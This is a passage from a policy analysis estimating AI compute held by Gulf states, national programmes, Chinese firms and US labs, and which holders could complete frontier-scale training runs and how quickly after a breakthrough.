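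On the third test, staff and software, HUMAIN has announced more than it has done. It says it will own its whole technology stack and operate it in Saudi Arabia. It also says that what it calls the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, will be available there in December 2026 (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Hosting such a model takes much less skill than inventing a training method or scaling one up.

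Washington controls Saudi Arabia's access to chips more tightly than the UAE's. The kingdom isn't in the favoured group of countries that the UAE joined in July (Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, 2026). HUMAIN also has no equivalent of G42's temporary exemption, so it has to seek new approval for every chip beyond its licence. Members of Congress are trying to tighten the rules further. In November 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass a group of chip-control bills, which supporters hoped to attach to the annual defence bill.

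Nvidia has some influence too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personal relationships with Gulf leaders and was the main promoter of sovereign AI, is stepping down. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that he expects Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts, probably with more checks on how customers use the chips, and to announce fewer new ones.

### Public machines and national programmes

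The table shows other governments' main AI computing projects as they stood at the end of 2025, using figures from the governments, laboratories and companies involved. The H100e column assumes that new Nvidia chips are Blackwells.

| Project | Chips | Approximate H100e | Status at the end of 2025 | Who decides their use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, national programme | 260,000 Nvidia | 650,000 | Announced in October 2025 | Government (up to 50,000 chips); Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver (the rest) |
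| European Union, AI gigafactories | About 100,000 at each of up to five sites | 250,000 a site | Planned | Public and private partners |
| Norway, Stargate Norway | 100,000 Nvidia | 250,000 | Announced, due in late 2026 | Nscale and Aker build; OpenAI named as a customer |
| United States, Solstice (Argonne laboratory) | 100,000 Nvidia | 250,000 | Announced in October 2025 | Energy Department, with Oracle and Nvidia |
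| United States, El Capitan (Livermore laboratory) | About 44,000 AMD | 44,000 | Running | Energy Department, mainly for nuclear weapons research |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 of mixed makes | Hard to convert | Available to rent | Private clouds own the chips; the government subsidises users |
| Germany, JUPITER | About 24,000 Nvidia | 24,000 | Running | Jülich research centre and the EU's supercomputing body |
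| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 Nvidia | 6,100 | Running | AIST, a public research institute |
| United Kingdom, Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia | 5,400 | Running | University of Bristol, with government funding |

The machines that public bodies fully controlled were small. JUPITER, ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI together had about 36,000 H100e, little more than Meta used for the largest training run it reported in 2025. Every project in the table with more than 100,000 H100e was still a plan, and private companies were involved in all of them.

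Small machines could still be useful after a breakthrough if the new method needed only a few thousand chips. The University of Bristol has no American tenant to displace, and redirecting its machine would mainly interrupt research projects. India's scheme would be harder to use, because the chips belong to several private clouds and the government would have to gather them from scattered customers. A publicly funded laboratory would also need people who understood the method, and most people who have trained frontier models work for companies.

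South Korea is the most serious contender outside the Gulf. If its programme is completed, the government's share alone would be about 125,000 H100e. Naver's planned 60,000 chips would be about 150,000 H100e. Naver already trains large language models, so the country depends less on foreign researchers than Saudi Arabia does. But South Korea's chips would be split among at least five organisations, four of them companies with their own commercial needs. The government would have to persuade or compel them to pool their machines before it could attempt a run using anything close to the national total.

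The US government owns large machines and also writes the export rules. It could clear El Capitan for an urgent project, but that would displace nuclear weapons research. According to Epoch, national laboratories use their large clusters for traditional scientific computing as well as AI. Even Solstice, at 250,000 H100e, would be much smaller than the fleets of the companies the government might want to overtake.

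The US could block exports of the most advanced AI chips to most of the other countries in the table, but it currently doesn't. Its regulations require a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world. Under current guidance, the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain groups of countries, and for companies headquartered in China or other places under US arms embargoes. South Korea, India and European states are outside those groups. The department could start requiring licences for them by reversing the guidance, without writing a new worldwide rule. This would affect future deliveries much more than machines already running in Jülich or Bristol.

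### An independent option, or a hosting business

One reading of the Gulf projects is that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are acquiring the option to train frontier models themselves. A report by the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee says the end of Biden-era caps on chip purchases will let the UAE build some of the world's most powerful AI supercomputers. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the UAE as betting heavily on AI while trying to balance its relations with the United States and China, so its interests may not always match Washington's.

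The other is that these states supply land, power and money for capacity that Americans control. The Middle East Institute's memo, which supports the chip sales, argues that the sales keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack". The policy is older than the Trump administration. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Biden administration backed Microsoft's partnership with G42 while tightening restrictions on chips.

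For 2027, the second reading fits the evidence better. OpenAI would use the first block at Stargate UAE and manage it with Oracle. HUMAIN has promised most of its next 84 megawatts to an American customer. Under the July rule, American companies can keep importing chips into the UAE indefinitely, while G42 can do so only until April. If a breakthrough came early in 2027, the Gulf would mainly provide OpenAI with one more large site.

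The first reading could become more accurate later. The strongest evidence for it is the permanent exemption for Emirati government agencies. A ministry can buy advanced chips without a licence, run them itself and keep Americans out of the building. So far, no public evidence shows that any ministry has bought enough for a frontier-scale run, and a ministry would also have trouble finding staff. The exemption doesn't cover contractors, so if G42's approval lapsed, a ministry might need a US licence to have G42 use newly delivered chips on its behalf.

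Gulf states may also gain influence as investors, because a lab that needs more money from Abu Dhabi might hesitate to cut off the UAE's ministries. In return for access to chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says the UAE has reaffirmed its commitment to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were also discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

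A host government could also take over the machines. The UAE would hardly need to seize G42, since its national security adviser already controls the company. Moving G42's chips to a ministry might not break the July chip rule, because a transfer needs no licence when every end user is on the approved list, and government agencies are on it. Removing OpenAI and Oracle would be harder and would put the agreement between the two governments at risk. The UAE would gain about 250,000 H100e, which it would have to find staff to run, and would probably lose the other seven-eighths of the computing power that Epoch expects at the site by 2028.

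## China's chips and the state's power to pool them

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 1 million H100e, or about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google alone had nearly five times as much. The Chinese government might make up some of the difference by ordering many owners to put their chips to the same use, which no American company can do to its rivals. How much that would help depends on where the chips are and how well they work together.

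The figure of 1 million covers only chips that Epoch AI believes companies based in mainland China bought through official channels. Adding smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad would more than double the total.

### Smuggled, home-made and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e. At the top of its range, 1.6 million, most of the AI compute in China would be smuggled. Some of these chips would be hard to gather for one job because they were sold in small batches. A dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. But the two largest alleged schemes each involved tens of thousands of chips.

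ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up everything that Chinese companies could use.

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
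| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips. Smaller makers that Epoch doesn't count made the rest. The largest of them is Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, with about 70,000. The rented chips belong to companies such as Oracle, so adding them to a table of owners would count them twice.

A second ChinaTalk article worked from the workload of Chinese models and also reached 2.8 million, but its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match is weaker support than it appears. Customs records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch's official and smuggled totals for the end of 2025 add up to a little over 8 per cent, so a reasonable working figure for compute inside the country is roughly 1.7 or 1.8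 million H100e.

### New chips in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to ship. Huawei's main problem is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a chip's processor. It is using up its stock of foreign memory this year, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

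The shortage also affects what the chips are good for. Half of this year's chips are Ascend 950PRs, which have slower memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads a prompt. Almost any other Huawei chip would be more useful to a state that wanted to train a new model.

Chinese companies could have had far more Nvidia chips by now. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing H200 export applications case by case, and it approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The main obstacle this time was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August Beijing was letting in H200s case by case and requiring each company to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to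 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explanation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s in the quarter to late October, or 80,000 to 110,000 chips at the prices Epoch used for 2025. That is far fewer than 600,000, so Nvidia may have sold many of the Hong Kong chips earlier, or the reported number may be too high.

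If Huawei had made three-quarters of its 2026 output by the end of September, Chinese companies would have officially owned about 1.8 million H100e, a little under 5 per cent of the world's roughly 39 million. The stockpile in Hong Kong, if it is real, would raise that to about 6 per cent. The stockpiled chips are the closest thing to idle chips that Beijing could release simply by approving it, though someone would still have to install and power them.

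### Which companies have them

Epoch groups all Chinese buyers together, so a list of individual holders has to rely on information about specific sites and deals. In the table, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has faster memory than the 950PR, counts as half an H100.

| Holder | Known chips | Approximate H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Horinger data centre, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | Running |
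| DeepSeek | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | 80,000 | Planned, for inference |
| Tencent | 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan | 37,500 | Rented |
| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese-made chips | 17,000–38,000 if Huawei made them | Company's claim |
| ByteDance | Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and other sites | Very uncertain | Rented |
| Alibaba | T-Head chips and sites in South-East Asia | Very uncertain | Partly rented |
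| China Mobile | Gigawatt-scale data-centre parks | Very uncertain | Being built |

The named figures cover only a small part of the total. The holdings of telecom operators and local governments are the hardest to estimate. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that state-owned China Mobile is building AI data centres on a large scale, but a plan measured in gigawatts is little help in working out how many chips it has now.

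Horinger is the best-documented large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images that its computing capacity doubled between May and August 2026, when a third building opened. The three buildings hold about 19,000, 22,000 and 40,000 H100e and stand in two zones. The site has about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. It provides only about 480 H100e per megawatt supplied to its computing equipment, roughly half what Epoch assumed for OpenAI's fleet. A Chinese sprint would therefore need nearly twice as much electricity for the same rated speed.

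Huawei's better chips are scarce. DeepSeek, which develops some of China's leading models, plans to use 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, half the number Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on them.

### The best chips are abroad

The chips Chinese companies rent abroad are on average newer and easier to use than those in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their latest language models, and that Tencent had agreed to pay $1.2 billion for its B200s in Japan. US law allowed these deals.

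The distance between engineers in Beijing and the data centre probably matters little for large-scale training, because the chips in a training run exchange results with one another inside the data centre. Alibaba's and ByteDance's experience also suggests that distance isn't a serious problem. ChinaTalk's view is that delays in sending data so far probably rule out large-scale training, but a reader disputed this in a comment, making the point about chips and arguing that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

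Estimates of how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent depend heavily on the Johor cluster and on guesses about undiscovered deals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially. ChinaTalk's estimate would give Chinese companies about 11 per cent of that market, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

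A US rule issued in November 2026 threatens this supply. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are for American companies. The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

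Carnegie found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. If the United States applies the rule mainly to new chips, these customers could keep what they have well into the 2030s. If it cuts off existing tenants, ByteDance could lose its best place to start a large run. Either way, Beijing could tell a Chinese tenant what to run for as long as the Malaysian or Japanese operator kept providing the service, but it could not order the operator to hand over the machines.

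### Idle data centres and the national network

Press reports in 2025 described AI data centres in China as underused. These reports are hard to convert into a number of idle chips, partly because occupancy figures often measure how much space is filled. In the district around Huawei's Horinger site, for example, servers reportedly fill about 76 per cent of the racks. The remaining racks are empty, so they contain no idle chips, while the filled racks may contain idle servers.

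Location is probably one reason for low use. China has encouraged data centres in western regions with plenty of wind and solar power, while demand is growing fastest in the east. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 60 "intelligent computing" centres in 2023, a year into the "East Data, West Computing" programme, along with 633 large data centres of all kinds.

Software could be another reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will train on Western chips when they can get them, and accept higher costs on Chinese ones when they can't. A company whose code already runs on Nvidia chips may prefer to wait for time on a busy Nvidia cluster rather than move to idle Ascend chips.

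The government has responded with a national computing network that would link these sites and sell their capacity. By June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity, up 177 per cent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). An EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. The total is about 2.2 million H100e if officials are counting 16-bit operations, but only about 1.1 million if they are counting 8-bit operations, which an H100 does twice as fast.

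The network has more than 70 data links between major hubs and regions, and the government has approved 17 regional nodes. A national platform is gradually connecting the platforms of 31 provinces and other regions. Its marketplace has attracted more than 10,000 business users and 200 suppliers. This is progress in helping customers find capacity, but the number of users doesn't show how many idle chips have been put to use. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes the full plan as taking decades.

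The idle chips are probably too scattered to serve a frontier-scale run. If a fifth of the 1.8 million H100e inside China were idle, that would be 360,000 H100e, more than Colossus 1 has. But if they were spread evenly across 60 centres, each centre would have 6,000, about as many as Britain's Isambard-AI.

### Could the state pool chips faster than American rivals?

Beijing has some advantages in pooling chips. The industry ministry says it can now monitor computing power nationwide, which should help it find suitable sites. The H200 restrictions also show that the government will override its companies' wishes, even when they are short of chips. OpenAI and Google would have to negotiate before pooling their chips, whereas a Chinese official could tell two companies to cooperate the same day.

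Blocking a shipment at the border is much easier, though, than getting dozens of companies to stop their own work and run somebody else's code. To match the 0.6 to 1.3 million H100e that OpenAI could have redirected at the end of 2025, Beijing would also have had to take between a third and nearly three-quarters of all the AI compute in China, including smuggled chips whose owners might not want to declare them.

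Mixing chip types would then waste some of the pooled capacity. Suppose engineers combined 50,000 H100s with 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, for a rated total of 75,000 H100e. If every chip got the same share of the work in each step, the H100s would spend half their time waiting for the Ascends, and the cluster would perform like 50,000 H100s. Engineers could recover some of the lost third by giving the Ascends less work, but they would have to make two software systems produce compatible results at every step.

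Distance also makes chips harder to pool. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, says that a Chinese test network linking 40 cities achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure means little unless we know what task the network was running. Tasks that rarely exchange data can run almost as well across a continent as in one data centre, but a large training run is much harder to spread out.

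The state would do better to choose one experienced team and give it the largest uniform sites. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Huawei made the chips, the cluster was roughly as large as the one Meta used for its largest reported run in 2025. Beijing could also send new chips to the chosen team. Three months of Huawei's 2026 output is about 220,000 H100e, though much of it would be the 950PR chip.

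Pooling would work much better if the advantage came from running many copies of a finished model. The sites could then work separately, each using a version written for its own chips, and even the 950PRs would be useful. Chinese companies already have their own open-weight models to copy. Beijing could use a large part of the country's chips this way, but it would still have fewer chips than Google.

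## How many holders could run a given training run, and how soon

The size of the training run that a holder could complete depends on four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit rate. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100e does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day and 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A 90-day run therefore needs about 3,250 H100e for 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), 32,500 for 10²⁶, 325,000 for 10²⁷ and 3.25 million for 10²⁸.

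Ninety days is a realistic length for a training run. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site, Fairwater Atlanta, had enough capacity to complete about 70 runs of that size in the same time.

The 16-bit speed is a cautious assumption, because a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers gets twice the speed from an H100 and needs half as many chips. But the 16-bit figure is too high for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), notes that Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, while older chips are only twice as fast. Since H100e counts 8-bit speed, an H100e of Rubin chips would do less than half as much 16-bit training as an actual H100.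 This doesn't affect the fleets of late 2025, which contained no Rubins.

### How large recent runs are

Developers usually keep the size of their runs secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. backslashN points out that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

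A few days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because "most" allows for a few much larger Claude models. Nesov's working figure for one of the larger ones, Claude Fable 5.0, is 3 × 10²⁶. He expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023.

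Some useful runs are far smaller. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes an open research project that began a run on donated chips around the start of September and is due to finish pretraining on 1 December. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, and the training data contains 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 800 H100e could do that in 90 days.

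Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, reports a still smaller run in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic says its method matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, at a cost of around $500,000, and that a run ten times larger then beat every openly available base model on tests of text prediction. Those tests are weak evidence of how well the models would write software after further training, but they show how much a better method can reduce the hardware a developer needs.

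| Run | FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic's largest | about 10²⁴ | 325 | Company's chart |
| Marin | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 800 | Published model and data size |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | Outside estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 32,500 | Company's statement |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ | 98,000 | Nesov's guess |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | Outside estimate |
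| Anthropic's postponed run | perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 490,000 | Nesov's guess |

Even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have occupied less than 3 per cent of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A rival with 33,000 chips could have done a run of the same size, but it wouldn't have had Anthropic's methods or the results of the experiments behind them. McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if runs don't grow much.

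The size of a run is also a poor guide to what the model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A breakthrough in reinforcement learning could therefore improve an existing model without a new pretraining run, so its developer might need far fewer chips than the lines in the next table suggest.

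### Which holders pass each line

The table shows the largest of the four run sizes that each holder could complete in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The figures cover chips that were probably running at the end of 2025, with four exceptions. Tesla's figure is from September 2025 and Horinger's is from August 2026. The Chinese total includes chips that may not have been running, and Stargate UAE's first phase may only now be starting up.

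| Holder | H100e | With everything | With a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.4 million | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Microsoft | 2.4 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Meta | 1.8 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Amazon | 1.75 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Chinese state, pooling every chip in the country | about 1.75 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
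| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Oracle | 0.7 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 253,000 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| El Capitan (US) | 44,000 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 24,000 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,100 | 10²⁵ | none |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,400 | 10²⁵ | none |

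Ten holders could each pass 10²⁷ by using all their computing capacity, but they couldn't all do it at once. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from other companies in the table, so the same hardware appears in two rows. Google would only just pass 10²⁸, and to do so it would have to shut down Search, YouTube's recommendations and service to every cloud customer for three months.

A quarter is a more plausible share, though it overstates what Microsoft and Amazon could have used, because they had rented out most of their chips. If each company used only the capacity it could have redirected, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days under the low estimates. Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft would also have exceeded it under the high estimates. So between three and six companies, all American, could have attempted a 90-day run of that size at the end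 of 2025 without taking chips from outside customers.

Many more holders could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Dozens of owners outside the table may have tens of thousands of H100e, and a company with none could rent them. Renting the 32,500 H100e needed for a 90-day run would cost $230–320 million at the hourly price SpaceX charged in 2026, $3.30 to $4.50 per H100e. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost $23–32 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

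The number of chips in the world sets only a loose upper limit on how many holders could run a given training run. If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, they could have supported about 490 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or 49 of 10²⁷. But each 10²⁷ run would have needed about 325,000 H100e, and far fewer than 49 organisations had that many.

### Google and Stargate UAE

Google had bought 5 million H100e by the end of 2025. A quarter of them, 1.25 million, would do about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second at 40 per cent utilisation and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 23 days. But some of the 5 million were probably not yet in service. A quarter of the 3.4 million that were running would take 34 days, and the 500,000 in the low estimate of what Google could redirect would take 59 days.

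Google would probably have to split a run this large among several sites. This is becoming more practical because newer algorithms require sites to exchange results less often. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, still expect owners of large fleets to keep their advantage, since those owners can use the same algorithms on more chips.

Stargate UAE's first phase would have 253,000 H100e in two neighbouring buildings. If all of them were running, they would do about 10²⁰ FLOP a second and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. In 90 days they would reach 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's training used. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 12 days.

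Google could start a training run of 10²⁷ operations 11 weeks after OpenAI's team in Abu Dhabi and still finish first, using only a quarter of the chips it has running. It would lose that lead if it used the chips inefficiently across sites. At 12 per cent utilisation, Google's 850,000 chips would take almost as long as the 253,000 in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI has much more compute elsewhere, though, and would be unlikely to rely on the Abu Dhabi site alone.

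### How the list changes with utilisation and time

Forty per cent utilisation is a reasonable planning figure for a familiar method on a familiar cluster, but a new method might achieve much less at first. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model must generate many attempts at a task before it can learn from them, and the speed of generating text depends heavily on the chip's memory speed. The table shows how many H100e a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs at different utilisation levels.

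| Utilisation | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.95 million | 650,000 | 325,000 |
| 30% | 1.3 million | 433,000 | 217,000 |
| 40% | 975,000 | 325,000 | 163,000 |
| 50% | 780,000 | 260,000 | 130,000 |

At 20 per cent utilisation, only Google could reach 10²⁷ in 90 days with a quarter of its running chips. At 30 per cent, Microsoft would also reach it comfortably, while Meta, Amazon and OpenAI would exceed it by less than 5 per cent, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in their chip counts. The Chinese state, with its mixed chips, would probably fall short.

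More holders could complete the run if they had more time. Over 180 days at 40 per cent, a quarter of the fleet would also be enough for Anthropic, CoreWeave and Oracle, and SpaceXAI would fall short by a few thousand chips. But a rival that finished in 30 days could have used its model for five months by then. Even Google would need slightly more than a quarter of its running chips to finish in 30 days at 40 per cent.

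Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer could get a better result by starting later with better chips and algorithms. A nine-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 108,000 H100e, so Tesla could in principle do one. After a breakthrough, though, further improvements would probably follow quickly, and a nine-month run could be out of date well before it finished.

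Fleet growth in 2026 changes the list more than any of this. If every holder's stock has doubled, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Oracle could each now exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days with a quarter of their fleet, at 40 per cent utilisation. SpaceXAI may not be able to, because SpaceX has rented so much of its new capacity to Anthropic and Google. A 90-day run of 10²⁸ FLOP takes 3.25 million H100e. OpenAI should have more than 5 million by the end of the year, enough for such a run if it stopped everything else. To do it with a quarter of its fleet, a holder would need 13 million, well above what even the largest would have.

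### How much compute a discovery takes

Before giving 300,000 chips to a new method, a holder would want some evidence that it works. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* measures how much hardware researchers needed for past discoveries. It catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each one's original paper.

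The amounts of compute are small. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. By the formula above, a single H100 could repeat them all in little more than a day. About half of the 36 improvements could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, and a similar share with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

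Nine of the improvements took almost no FLOP. These were mostly faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But one of them, ZeRO, which divides a model's memory between chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

These requirements are growing quickly. Excluding cases with negligible FLOP, the total FLOP used to develop each improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a month of experiments on a cluster of about 1,000 H100s.

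The study omits failed experiments, which could easily have used more compute than the successful ones. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, methods that closed labs kept secret, and most of the later work that showed which ideas still helped in much larger models. But researchers with less hardware might have found ways to test the same ideas with less compute. The evidence is enough to show that a holder doesn't need a huge fleet to discover something important. Magic made the same point in September 2026, when it wrote that it had turned to algorithmic efficiency because it didn't yet have 100,000 chips.

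A large fleet helps more with the next stage, testing whether the method keeps working as models grow. Magic trained models with roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and fitted a curve to the results to predict what a larger run would achieve. Marin's researchers published a forecast of their model's score before training finished. Test runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, done one after the other on 25,000 H100e, would take about 13 days in total. On 1,000 H100e, the smaller test would take a month and the larger one almost ten months. With 850,000 H100e, Google could run 34 of the larger tests at once, each with a different version of the method.

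### The delay before the main run

Besides running tests, the holder has to free the chips, connect them, prepare the data and adapt its code, and its first attempt may fail. The table gives rough estimates of the delay for two kinds of holder: a lab that already trains large models on the chips it would use, and a holder whose customers are renting the chips or whose engineers have never used them for training.

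| Step | Lab with a suitable cluster | Holder with rented-out or unfamiliar chips |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing chips | Hours to a week | 3–6 months |
| Networking | None | Weeks to months |
| Preparing data | Days | 1–2 months |
| Adapting code | Days | 1–3 months |
| Small-scale tests | 2–3 weeks | 1–3 months |
| Failed attempts | 1–2 weeks | A month or more |
| Total, with some steps overlapping | 3–6 weeks | 6–12 months |

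The estimates of how long it takes to free chips are the best supported. They come from the Colossus 1 deal, under which Anthropic got its first chips within days but SpaceX would have to wait about five months to get any back. Buying new chips is no quicker, since Epoch AI assumes they enter service six weeks to six months after sale.

Networking can take no time if the chips already form a training cluster. Otherwise, it can delay everything else, as SpaceX found at Colossus 1. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how long the networking takes, so the table's range is a guess.

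The data and code a training run needs depend on the discovery. A better way to train on text could reuse the data a lab already has, but a new form of reinforcement learning might require thousands of new tasks and a way to score each one. Adapting code should take a few days if the new chips are the same kind as the old ones. Moving it to a different make of chip can take much longer, as Anthropic's years of work on its own software suggest.

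A large holder loses less time when an attempt fails. Labs save copies of a model during training, so they usually lose hours at most when a chip breaks. If the method itself is flawed, they may have to start again. If the flaw appeared halfway through a run of 10²⁷ operations, Google, using a quarter of its running chips, would have lost 17 days, and OpenAI's team at Stargate UAE would have lost 58.

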